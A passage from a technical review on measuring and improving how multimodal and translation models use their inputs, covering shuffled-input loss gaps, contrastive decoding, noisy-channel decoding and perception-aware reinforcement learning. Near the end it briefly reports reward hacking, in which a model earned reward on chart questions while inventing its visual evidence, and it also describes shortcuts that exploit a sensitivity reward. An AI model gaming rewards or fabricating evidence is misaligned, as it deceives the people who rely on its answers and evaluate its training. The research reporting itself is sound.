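3. Compute it again with the inputs shuffled across examples. Use the same shuffle every time, and don't exchange identical inputs.
4. Repeat both calculations for only the tokens that the input should determine, such as numbers, names and colours.
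5. Let the model generate freely from several different inputs, without random sampling, and check whether the outputs differ and whether each fits its own reference better than another example's.

The fourth step is needed because a few important tokens barely affect an average. For these tokens, Ge and colleagues used digits in documents and the leading digits of screen coordinates. *MMRPT* (2025) has a text-only language model mark the parts of a caption that a reader could not infer from the rest. For question answering, one can separately score the items that need the input. Foo and colleagues classed 26.2 to 39.5% of the items in three audio benchmarks as solvable from text. A combined score can also hide a growing imbalance. *Rethinking the Text-Vision Reasoning Imbalance in MLLMs* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that the gap between text-centred and vision-centred performance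 widens during standard training.

Identical outputs for different inputs are a clear sign of failure, but a model whose outputs vary may still be ignoring most of its input, for example by responding only to the length of a recording. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) measures both the share of answers that stay the same when the image is shuffled and the change in accuracy.

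Shuffling the inputs is usually a safer comparison than replacing them with zeros. In *Loop Before You Leap*, Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models that received one vector per image. When zeros replaced the image vectors, three training runs of the same model scored 18.9%, 42.7% and 43.8% on questions about pictures. Shuffling the vectors had a much more consistent effect, lowering the score by 4.1 points on average with a standard deviation of 1.0.

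Their results also show why the validation pairs must be new. On captions from the training data, shuffling raised the loss by about 1.5 nats per token, from roughly 1.9. A model could produce this gap by memorising which caption belongs to which image, so Hotta and colleagues conclude from it only that the model relies on the image for familiar examples.

Many recent studies make such comparisons only once. *Mizar* (2026), for example, reports that its audio-language model lost 8.23 points on a benchmark when silence replaced the recordings and 9.24 points when unrelated recordings replaced them. Ge and colleagues instead repeated their test every billion training tokens.

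### Reading the curves

The table shows four invented training runs. Each cell gives the validation loss in bits per token, first with matched inputs and then with shuffled inputs. The language model trained on the targets alone has a loss of 3.0.

| Pattern | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 4.0 / 4.0 | 3.3 / 3.3 | 3.0 / 3.0 |
| Late gap | 4.0 / 4.0 | 3.3 / 3.3 | 2.6 / 3.1 |
| Shrinking gap | 3.7 / 4.2 | 3.1 / 3.4 | 2.9 / 3.0 |
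| Shuffled loss far above the language model's | 3.6 / 4.2 | 2.7 / 4.0 | 2.3 / 4.8 |

The matched loss falls steadily in all four runs, so by itself it would not reveal a problem in any of them.

If the model ends up no better than a language model trained without the input, either it ignores its input or the input is uninformative. One way to tell which is to add an artificial signal to the input that determines some of the output words, and see whether the model learns to use it with the same training.

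**Late gap.** Halfway through, this run is identical to the one above, so the absence of a gap early in training doesn't show that none will appear. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) may have seen this pattern in *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* In models without a vision encoder, the loss on text paired with images fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply. During the drop, attention to the image in one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model rose from 0.217 to 0.645. They suggest that the model learns slowly from image tokens at first because these tokens receive corrections only when the text attends to them. Attention is indirect evidence, and measuring the loss with shuffled images before and after the drop would be a better test.

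Waiting doesn't always help, since Ge and colleagues' models showed no such drop in 40 billion tokens. To test what the models were learning from the image, the researchers also shuffled the patches within each image, which keeps colours and textures but destroys the arrangement, including any readable text. On photographs with captions, the models gained 0.30 to 0.50 nats from colours and textures after the first billion tokens, but at most 0.03 from the arrangement. An early gap may therefore reflect only a crude use of the input. If the slow growth on documents continued, the models would need more than 900 billion tokens to match a model with a pretrained encoder.

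A shrinking gap may mean that the model is relying less on its input, or that it has learned to predict more words from the prefix and still uses the input where it matters. Measuring the loss gap on input-dependent tokens helps to distinguish the two. If the gap stays wide on those tokens, the overall decline is probably harmless.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example of real damage, measured in accuracy instead of loss, in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on geometry problems by rewarding correct answers. Over 400 steps, its benchmark accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44%, but it got worse at locating a named point in a plot and reading the point's coordinates. Its accuracy on that task, tested on pairs of images with different answers, fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

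A gap also doesn't show what the model learned from the images during training. In a shorter run, Ye and colleagues replaced every training image with a grey canvas. The model still improved about half as much as it did when trained with real images, provided it was tested with real images. The training had apparently improved other skills that the model could combine with the vision it already had.

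**Shuffled loss far above the language model's.** This usually means that the model uses its input and follows a wrong one into wrong predictions. Even an exact model behaves this way. For any text $y$, averaging over unrelated inputs gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)\big] \;\ge\; -\log_2 \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[p(y \mid x)\big] = -\log_2 p(y)$$

so its shuffled loss can't be lower than the loss without an input. At the end of the fourth run, the gap of 2.5 bits consists of 0.7 bits that the right input adds over the language model and 1.8 bits of harm from the wrong one. Only the first part is a benefit. The comparison is meaningless early in training, when the loss is high simply because the model hasn't learned the language yet.

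Ge and colleagues' model with a pretrained encoder showed the same effect. Replacing the correct image with a grey one raised the caption loss by 1.49 nats, and replacing it with another example's image raised the loss by 2.09. Even the grey-image gap partly reflects dependence on having an image, because this model predicted captions worse without one than the encoder-free model did (3.61 nats against 3.29). The gap can therefore grow because the loss measured without the right input rises, so it is better to plot both losses than only their difference.

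Small changes in the loss gap between grey and real images may be noise. For captions, the gap varied by 0.03 to 0.05 nats from one checkpoint to the next. Models with nearly equal validation losses can also differ in how much they use the image. When Ge and colleagues trained one model with batches four times larger, it reached almost the same validation loss as with the smaller batches (1.433 against 1.432). However, it made less use of the arrangement of the image in every category and got 39.5% of the leading coordinate digits right, compared with 44.6%.

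### The margin in translation

Miao and colleagues turned the comparison with a language model into both a diagnostic and a training objective. For each correct word, they define the margin

$$\Delta_t = p_{\mathrm{NMT}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) - p_{\mathrm{LM}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

where the first probability comes from the translation model and the second from the language model trained jointly with it. The margin always has the same sign as the pointwise gain in bits, but it treats rare words differently. If the source raises the probability of a surname from 0.001 to 0.05, it adds 5.6 bits, yet the margin is only 0.049. A small margin is also normal for articles and other function words.

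Miao and colleagues noticed that training sentences in which many words had a negative margin were often not translations of their source at all. In one pair, where more than half of the English tokens had a negative margin, the Chinese sentence says that twins differ in character, while the English asks how somebody's mother kept the peace between two very different men.

They trained the two models together for 150,000 steps, then froze the language model and trained the translation model for another 150,000 steps with an additional loss:

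$$\mathcal{L}_M = \sum_t \big(1 - p_{\mathrm{NMT}}(t)\big)\,\frac{1 - \Delta_t^5}{2}$$

This token-level objective penalises small margins, especially where the translation model is unsure of the correct word. The sentence-level objective also drops a training pair from the loss while the share of its tokens with a negative margin is at or above a threshold, which was 30% for English to German and Chinese to English and 40% for English to French. The table gives the BLEU scores.

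| Training | English to German | Chinese to English | English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model alone | 27.22 | 25.75 | 41.07 |
| With a joint language model | 27.97 | 25.90 | 41.14 |
| With the token-level objective | 28.47 | 26.94 | 41.56 |
| With the sentence-level objective | 28.58 | 27.25 | 41.70 |

The total gains are 1.36, 1.50 and 0.63 points, but for German more than half came from joint training, before either objective was added. Three annotators rated 100 translations from Chinese on a five-point scale. Faithfulness to the source rose from 4.04 to 4.41 and fluency from 4.66 to 4.91.

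The objective rewards a larger margin, so the rise in the average margin from 0.33 to 0.44 isn't independent evidence that the model uses its source more. With the language model frozen, the only way to widen the margin is to make the correct word more probable, as ordinary training does. The language model affects only how strongly the additional loss pushes on each word, and with the fifth power this effect is often slight. If the translation model gives a word a probability of 0.5, the push stays between 0.50 and 0.56 as the language model's probability for that word ranges from 0 to 0.9.

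Some of the gain may therefore come from penalising uncertain words, whatever the language model predicts. Replacing the margin term with a constant would test this, but the paper's ablations don't include it. Removing the other factor, $1 - p_{\mathrm{NMT}}$, lowered the Chinese-to-English score from 26.94 to 25.85, no better than joint training alone.

The filter can also reject good pairs. In a sample of the Chinese-English training data, 12.45% of tokens had a negative margin after joint training. If these tokens were scattered at random, about 12% of ten-token sentences would reach the 30% threshold, but well under 1% of forty-token sentences would. As a monitor, the share of negative margins is most useful for choosing which pairs a person should check.

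### Codes, alignments and gradients

In a variational autoencoder, a KL term that falls to zero during training is a warning sign, and Bowman and colleagues used it to recognise posterior collapse. Another signal is the number of active units, the components of the code whose average value varies noticeably between sentences. *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs* (Long, Cao and Cheung, 2019) reports a collapsed model with a KL term of 0.0 and no active units. Its loss per text was 328.6, almost the same as an ordinary language model's 328.0.

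A higher KL term isn't necessarily better. When He and colleagues hid some of the preceding words from the decoder during training, the KL term rose to 5.4 and six units became active, but the loss worsened to 330.7. The KL term can even be positive when the code carries no information, if the encoder gives every sentence the same distribution and it differs from the prior. He and colleagues therefore estimated the mutual information between code and sentence on validation data after every epoch. A KL term near zero can also be a false alarm early in training, when the encoder may lag behind a decoder that has begun to use the code.

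In attention-based speech synthesis, engineers watch for an alignment, a pattern in which attention moves steadily through the text as the speech proceeds. If $A_{s,t}$ is the attention from audio frame $s$ to text symbol $t$, for $S$ frames and $T$ symbols, the diagonal attention rate in *MultiSpeech* (2020) is essentially

$$r = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{|s - (S/T)\,t| \,\le\, b} A_{s,t}$$

which is the share of attention within a band of width $b$ on either side of the diagonal. A long pause can push a correct alignment out of the band, and a model trained to increase $r$, as in that paper, may show a neat diagonal for that reason alone.

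Averaging over all attention heads can also hide an alignment. *Improving Robustness of LLM-based Speech Synthesis by Learning Monotonic Alignment* (2024) found the alignment only in certain heads and notes that it can take many training steps to form, especially with long recordings. *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports such heads in the recent synthesisers Qwen3-TTS and VoxCPM2, and in the Qwen model it examined, they stay the same across texts and speakers. It should therefore be possible to identify these heads once and monitor only them.

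Liu and colleagues propose a more direct check, which tests whether a speech recogniser can recover the text from the synthesised audio. The recogniser has no language model that could correct mistakes in the audio. For monitoring, the audio should come from free-running generation, because under teacher forcing a model that copies the previous correct frame would also produce intelligible speech.

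Gradients, the corrections that training sends back through the network, are the hardest of these signals to interpret. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model leaves the image pathway with too little gradient, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) infers something similar from the much larger amount of text in training. But a small gradient at the encoder's output can mean either that the decoder ignores the input or that it has already learned to use it. The gradient's size also depends on arbitrary scaling. Doubling the encoder's output and halving the weights that read it leaves every prediction unchanged but halves the gradient there.

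*See-Saw Modality Balance* (2025) tracks learning by attaching simple classifiers to the image and text representations and comparing their losses. The comparison can show that an encoder is falling behind, but not whether a decoder uses what the encoder has learned.

A gradient of exactly zero throughout the input pathway is much easier to interpret. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) describes a design in which a separate branch processes the image while the upper layers handle only text. The loss covers only text tokens, and their predictions don't depend on the branch's output, so the branch receives no gradient and cannot learn. Checking the gradient after the first few training steps would catch this mistake before the long run begins.

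## Which changes make a model use its input more, and what do they show about the causes?

A remedy that works is evidence about the cause it targets. If giving the input more weight improves a model without further training, the model probably had the information but gave it too little weight. If only further training helps, the model may never have learned to extract that information. Remedies usually change other things too, so this evidence depends on good controls.

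### Counting the input's evidence more than once

The simplest remedies change only how a trained model chooses each token. Contrastive decoding picks the token $v$ with the highest score

$$s(v) = \log p(v \mid y_{<t}, x) + \alpha\big[\log p(v \mid y_{<t}, x) - \log p(v \mid y_{<t})\big]$$

The bracket is the pointwise gain, and $\alpha$ is its weight. By Bayes' rule, $p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)$ is proportional to $p(v \mid y_{<t})\,p(x \mid y_{<t}, v)$, the language prior times the evidence from the input. Substituting this gives

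$$e^{s(v)} \propto p(v \mid y_{<t})\; p(x \mid y_{<t}, v)^{1+\alpha}$$

The rule therefore counts the prior once and the input's evidence $1+\alpha$ times. If the model's probabilities are exact, any $\alpha$ above zero overweights the evidence. If the model instead underweights the evidence by raising it to a power $\beta$ below 1, the rule changes that power to $\beta(1+\alpha)$, which is correct when $\alpha = 1/\beta - 1$. For example, a model that gives the evidence half its proper weight needs $\alpha = 1$. If the model ignores its input completely, $\beta$ is zero and no value of $\alpha$ helps.

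In an invented example, a photograph shows a blue banana and the model has partly registered the colour. Logarithms are base 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.5.

| Next word | Without the image | With the image | Gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.85 | −1.42 |
| blue | 0.02 | 0.40 | 4.32 | 0.84 |
| green | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.32 | −3.16 |

The contrastive rule chooses "blue" where ordinary decoding chooses "yellow". But the rule amplifies any change the image makes to the model's probabilities, even a wrong one. In the earlier example, where the model misread the banana as green with a probability of 0.80, the same weight would raise that probability to 0.96.

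The rule can also favour nonsensical tokens. With $\alpha = 1$, a token whose probability the image raises from one in a hundred million to one in a thousand would score far higher than "blue". Most versions therefore consider only tokens to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call the rule context-aware decoding and apply it to language models that are given a text to summarise or consult. It raised LLaMA's factuality scores on summaries by 14.3%, and it worked especially well when the text contradicted what the model had learned. Classifier-free guidance, which comes from image generation, uses the same formula written differently. It starts from the prediction without the input and moves $1+\alpha$ times the distance to the prediction with the input. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic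 with Classifier-Free Guidance*, used it to strengthen a prompt's influence on a language model, and report gains comparable to doubling the number of parameters.

These methods need two predictions per token, which *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) counts as twice the usual computation. A model with twice the parameters would also need about twice the computation, so guidance mainly saves memory compared with using the larger model.

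### Contrast in translation

Waldendorf, Haddow and Birch (2024), in *Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Machine Translation Models*, contrasted a translation model with a copy of itself that received less from the encoder. They tested two sizes of M2M on 21 language pairs. In the main version, they scaled the copy's cross-attention weights to 1% of their normal values. Their setting corresponds to $\alpha = 1$.

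Hallucinations were first identified in the models' ordinary translations, using low source contribution, repeated phrases and poor quality scores. The table gives the average COMET score, a learned measure of translation quality, for the sentences whose ordinary translations were hallucinations and for all others. The averages leave out the two Pashto directions, one of which had far more hallucinations than any other pair. The dynamic version weakens the contrast when the model is confident.

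| Model | Decoding | First produced hallucinations | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million parameters | Ordinary | 47.4 | 77.4 |
| 418 million parameters | Contrastive | 62.0 | 74.3 |
| 418 million parameters | Dynamic | 60.7 | 77.0 |
| 1.2 billion parameters | Ordinary | 54.4 | 80.8 |
| 1.2 billion parameters | Contrastive | 65.4 | 78.2 |
| 1.2 billion parameters | Dynamic | 61.3 | 80.6 |

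The largest gains are 14.6 and 11.0 points, but few sentences benefit. In the smaller model, 1,368 of about 38,000 sentences had produced hallucinations. When the two columns are weighted by these numbers, the contrastive rule lowered the overall average by about 2.5 points. The dynamic version left the average roughly unchanged but repaired fewer sentences, with 718 hallucinations remaining compared with 318 under the contrastive rule. Waldendorf and colleagues therefore suggest using the rule only after a detector has flagged a translation.

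Some of the gain may have nothing to do with the source. The researchers chose these sentences because the first translation was bad, so almost any second attempt would probably score higher on average. Their contrast between the larger and smaller models, which didn't restrict the source, gives a rough idea of how much higher. With that method, these sentences scored between 54.2 and 58.1 depending on the version, at most 4 points above ordinary decoding.

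The amount of source information removed from the copy also mattered. In the larger model, spreading the copy's attention evenly over the source raised the score only to 57.4, while hiding the most attended source token raised it to 60.5 and scaling down all the attention raised it to 65.4. This is good evidence that the models had usable source information and gave it too little weight. The repaired translations often still contained errors, and the gains were small in directions where the model translates badly anyway, such as English to Swahili, since contrast can't supply knowledge that a model lacks.

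Waldendorf and colleagues also compared their method with one by Sennrich and colleagues, in which the second prediction comes from the same model given a random wrong source. Sennrich's method raised the score on hallucinated sentences from 50.0 to 63.8 and left the score on the others almost unchanged (77.3 and 77.5). The comparison isn't clean, because the two experiments used different software and settings. But a wrong source may produce a better prediction to subtract, because the decoder still works normally. A decoder that has lost nearly all its cross-attention is in an unfamiliar state, like the zeroed decoders of Ma and colleagues that predicted text badly.

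### When the language prior is right

Favero and colleagues derived M3ID, their decoding rule for image captions, by assuming that a model uses the image less as the caption gets longer. In the notation above, $\beta$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the weight on the gain is $e^{\lambda t} - 1$. With their preferred $\lambda$ of 0.02, the weight is 0.2 at the tenth token, 1.7 at the fiftieth and 6.4 at the hundredth. The rule doesn't change the prediction when the model gives any token a probability above 0.3.

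In a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, M3ID reduced the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture from 8.1% to 5.9%. A contrast with constant weight reached 6.3%, so M3ID's growing weight added little. The baseline chose its words partly at random, whereas M3ID, as defined in its paper, always takes the highest-scoring token, which could explain some of the improvement. In a separate set of runs, the baseline scored 8.0%, a nearly inactive version of M3ID 7.3%, and the full method 5.8%, so removing the randomness may account for about a third of the improvement.

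A stronger correction, with $\lambda$ at 0.1, raised the share of invented objects again, to 7.2%, and the captions mentioned only 45.5% of the objects in the pictures, down from 53.5% at baseline. Favero and colleagues give the example of a picture of a man with a dog on a leash, where the method might omit the man. The rule favors words that the text did not suggest, but the leash already suggests a person, so the image adds little to the probability of "man".

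Yes-or-no tests can make M3ID look better than it is. In POPE, which asks whether a given object is in a picture, half the correct answers are "yes". The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA answered "yes" 83.7% of the time, with 63.8% accuracy. With M3ID, it answered "yes" 61.8% of the time, with 77.5% accuracy. These figures imply that its rate of "yes" answers fell from 70% to 34% for absent objects and from 97% to 89% for present ones. Under the standard model of signal detection, LLaVA could have reached about 76% accuracy by answering "no" more often, without using the image any better.

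Other papers have criticised contrastive methods on similar grounds. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) calls the improvements on POPE highly misleading. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) concludes that the gains on standard benchmarks reflect a change in decoding behaviour, and asks for comparisons with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token.

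Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, tested what happens when a language model doesn't need its input. They gave models factual questions, each with a passage that restated the right answer, included a plausible wrong detail, or corrected the model's own wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that matched exactly.

| Passage | No passage | Passage, ordinary decoding | Passage, context-aware decoding |
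|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the answer | 58.4 | 77.6 | 60.4 |
| Contains a wrong detail | 60.4 | 36.2 | 11.4 |
| Corrects the model | 3.0 | 51.9 | 53.1 |

The rule lowered scores by 17 points on passages that contained the right answer and raised them by about 1 point on passages that corrected the model. When a judge model accepted differently worded answers, the rule lowered scores by 7 points even on the correcting passages.

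One question asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The passage named Michael Gambon, and under ordinary decoding the model gave that answer with or without the passage. Context-aware decoding produced "Richard Harris", the first actor. This could happen if the passage left "Gambon" at 0.90 and raised "Harris" from 0.001 to 0.05. With $\alpha = 1$, "Gambon" would score 0.90 (before taking logarithms) and "Harris" would score $0.05 \times 50 = 2.5$. The prior was already right, so the passage did not make "Gambon" more likely, and the rule favored "Harris" because of an irrelevant side effect of reading the passage.

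When the passages contained wrong details, however, the model was arguably right to follow them, because the prompt told it to use only the references. Relying more on the input made the answers less accurate because the input was wrong, and no decoding rule can determine from the two predictions alone which source is true.

Tao and Agrawal's own method chooses between the model's predictions with and without the passage. If the two are similar and the prediction without the passage is confident, it uses that one. Otherwise, it uses the prediction with the passage if that is confident, and applies a contrastive rule if not. The method scored 84.4, 66.0 and 64.1% on the three kinds of passage, though its thresholds were tuned on similar data. The contrastive rule decided only 1 to 2% of tokens, and removing it hardly changed the results. In these tasks, choosing which prediction to use mattered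 more than amplifying the difference between them.

### Making the output account for the input

Noisy-channel decoding scores an output by how well the input can be predicted from it. Bayes' rule turns the search for the most probable output into

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \; p(x \mid y)\, p(y)$$

A language model supplies $p(y)$. A channel model, trained to translate in the opposite direction, supplies $p(x \mid y)$, which is a product over the input words. If the output leaves something out, the corresponding input words become hard to predict. Suppose the Chinese word for "investigation" has a probability of 0.5 when the English sentence mentions an investigation and 0.001 when it doesn't. Leaving the investigation out of the English then lowers the channel model's log probability by about 9 bits. An ordinary model scores only the output words, so it has no separate penalty for an omission.

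With exact probabilities, $\log p(x \mid y)$ would equal the total gain over the sentence plus a constant, so the channel model would add nothing to the contrastive rule. In practice, the channel model is trained separately, so if explaining away has caused an ordinary model to underuse its source, that fault doesn't carry over. The channel model could develop the same fault in reverse, though, by predicting each source word from the previous source words instead of from $y$. In the extreme case, $p(x \mid y)$ would be the same for every output, and the ranking of outputs would depend only on the language model.

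*The Neural Noisy Channel* (Yu, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) tested this on Chinese-to-English translation, with 184,000 sentence pairs and 4.3 million additional English sentences for the language model.

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Direct model | 23.33 |
| Direct model and language model | 23.33 |
| Channel model and language model | 26.28 |
| All three | 26.44 |
| Standard attention model | 25.27 |

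Adding the language model to the direct model had no effect, so the extra English text can't explain the gain by itself. But the direct model was a weak baseline, because its design suits languages with similar word order. The channel system improved on the standard attention model by about 1 point. In one example, the direct model translated a sentence about the focus of a police investigation as "these are present at the current police", while the channel system's translation mentioned the investigation.

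They also trained systems to write headlines from the first sentences of news articles. With 1 million training pairs, the full combination scored 33.21 in ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the reference, compared with 31.25 for the direct model. With 3.8 million pairs, the gap shrank from about 2 points to 0.6. This fits the idea that a shortage of paired data is one reason models neglect their input, but in the first comparison the channel system also had more headlines to learn from than the direct model. Human raters preferred the noisy-channel summary for 212 sentences and the direct model's for 135, and had no preference for another 294.

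The method did worse than the direct model at inflecting German nouns, a task where a wrong output can account for the input as well as a right one. The direct model was right 87.7% of the time, and the channel model with its language model was right 78.1% of the time. A wrong plural usually reveals the base form as clearly as the correct plural does, so the channel score was probably little help in choosing between them. Combining the direct, channel and language models raised accuracy to 90.9%.

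Searching for the best output takes a lot of computation, because an exact search would have to try all 20,000 English words at every step and compute a probability for each of 30,000 Chinese words given each one. Yu and colleagues therefore took 20 candidates from the direct model and used the channel model to help select 10 of them. A word that isn't among the direct model's candidates can't be chosen, even if it would explain the source well.

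### Training a translator with a damaged prefix

*Paying More Attention to Source Context* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) starts from failures of Llama-2, which has no separate encoder. Asked to translate a Chinese sentence meaning "We just want you to honestly and sincerely say Sorry", the model generated "Sorry, I'm just an AI and I cannot lie to you." An attribution analysis showed that the word "Sorry" strongly influenced almost everything the model generated after it.

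They tried two changes to generation and one to training. The first gives extra attention to source words near the one being translated, and the second is contrastive decoding. The third, target-constrained tuning, trains the model on each sentence twice, once with the correct prefix and once with some prefix tokens masked. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \big[\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{y}_{<t}, x)\big] + \lambda D$$

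where $\tilde{y}_{<t}$ is the damaged prefix and $D$ measures how much the two predictions differ. The method resembles word dropout, and it is a milder relative of teacherless training, which hides the whole answer. The source stays complete, so the model can reduce $D$ by relying on the source instead of the masked words.

Annotators judged translations of 100 sentences.

| Method | Hallucinations | Other errors | Correct |
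|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| Extra attention to the source | 25% | 18% | 57% |
| Contrastive decoding | 26% | 20% | 54% |
| Ordinary tuning | 21% | 12% | 67% |
| Target-constrained tuning | 9% | 15% | 76% |

The first row isn't a fair baseline, because the researchers picked sentences whose original translations looked least like their sources. The two tuned models are easier to compare. Target-constrained tuning more than halved hallucinations but slightly increased other errors, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to ambiguity. Correct translations rose by 9 points, but with 100 sentences this difference could be due to chance.

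Automatic scores are less clear evidence of the mechanism. When the researchers tuned only a small set of added weights, target-constrained tuning raised BLEU on their full collection of difficult sentences by an average of 0.9 points over ordinary tuning. R-Drop, a general technique that makes a model's predictions agree when random parts of the network are switched off, raised BLEU by about 0.6 points and matched target-constrained tuning on COMET. Much of the gain in automatic scores may therefore come from more stable predictions, whether or not the model relies more on its source. The annotators did not judge R-Drop, so it is unclear whether it also reduces hallucinations.

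On general test sets, contrastive decoding raised or lowered BLEU by at most 0.2 points. On the difficult sentences, it raised COMET by 3.3 points on average. Most of this gain came from English to Chinese, which rose from 42.8 to 53.7, while the other three translation directions gained less than 1 point each. As in the M2M experiments, the method mostly helped where the model had been making serious errors.

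### Rewarding predictions that change with the image

In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, and training raises the probability of the answers that score above the group's average. If the score depends only on correctness, training doesn't reward the model for using an image it doesn't need. In *Thinking with Deltas* (2026), a model trained this way kept nearly 94% of its performance when blank images replaced the real ones. Training on the text alone gave slightly higher average accuracy than training with images (56.3% against 55.8%).

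Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, keeps the reward for correct answers and adds a term to the objective:

$$+\,\gamma\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x')\big)$$

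where $x'$ is the image with, typically, 60% of its patches hidden. This is the sensitivity $S_t$, which training now increases directly.

Average accuracy across the benchmarks rose from 47.9% to 49.9% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 58.8% to 61.7% in a 7-billion-parameter one. In the larger model, accuracy on a counting test rose from 73.9% to 89.8%, while the other three benchmarks that depend most on the image gained only 1.7 points on average. The paper's largest relative improvements, 17.5% overall and 19.1% on the benchmarks that depend most on the image, come from a comparison with a run that collapsed late in training. A manual count found 30.5% fewer perception errors. Greater sensitivity to the image did improve accuracy here, mostly on counting, which requires the model to inspect the picture closely.

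Too much weight on the new term made the models worse. The smaller model improved with $\gamma$ at 0.02, but at 0.04 its accuracy fell to 34.4%, well below that of ordinary GRPO. The larger model collapsed at 0.02, filling its reasoning with words unrelated to the problem, unless the researchers added a further penalty on uncertain predictions.

Such a collapse is possible because the term rewards any difference between the two predictions, whether or not it helps with the answer. Margin objectives at least depend on the probability of the correct word. A model can also increase the difference by predicting worse from masked images, since its answers to them are never scored in training. Hiding 60 to 80% of the image worked better than blacking it all out. A model can tell a diagram from a black rectangle without reading the diagram, and Wang and colleagues suggest that blacking out the whole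 image teaches the model to attend to the image regardless of its content.

Later methods try to make this shortcut harder:

- *VisualFLIP* (2026) masks only the region that contains the evidence, and uses the change in prediction only to rank answers that are equally correct. It acknowledges that unrelated words could still inflate the measure in much longer training.
- *Faithful-MR1* (2026) also masks the evidence, to find the tokens that depend on it. It then rewards correct answers that attend more to the image at those tokens than elsewhere.
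- *Thinking with Deltas* increases the difference for masked images but reduces it for slightly altered ones, so that the model learns to ignore harmless changes.

Requiring a correct final answer also doesn't guarantee that the model reads its input correctly. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model earned a high reward by answering a question about a chart correctly while inventing the visual evidence for its answer. A stricter training signal would reward the model only if it correctly answers the same question about two images that need different answers.

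### Training on questions that need the image

In June 2026, Singla and colleagues reported changing the training questions while keeping the objective the same. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B separately on each of four phrasings of the questions, with the vision encoder frozen. The reward required a correct answer in the right format. Their models had answered fewer than 10% of these questions correctly without the images, so guessing from the text would seldom earn a reward.

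| Phrasing | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten from the original question | 22.2% | 39.3% |
| Built from smaller questions in one step | 26.1% | 49.4% |
| Built from smaller questions in a conversation | 34.0% | 60.7% |
| Written from the image alone | 21.5% | 39.3% |

Each test had only 100 questions, and Singla and colleagues caution that some of the gain may come from better formatting. They put more weight on 200 questions from sources that weren't used in training, where accuracy rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%. But a model that has learned to finish its reasoning and state a clear answer will do that on new questions too, so this test doesn't rule out better formatting as a cause of the gain. The version trained on questions written from the image alone also didn't transfer best.

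Singla and colleagues conclude that training reduced their model's reliance on the text. Higher accuracy with the image doesn't establish this, and their main results don't include a test without images after training. Even that test wouldn't rule out what Ye and colleagues call a blind gain, like the improvement their model made when it trained on grey canvases. Repeating the Singla experiment with grey training images, and testing both the original and the grey-trained model with matched, mismatched and missing images, would show how much of the improvement comes from learning to read the picture.
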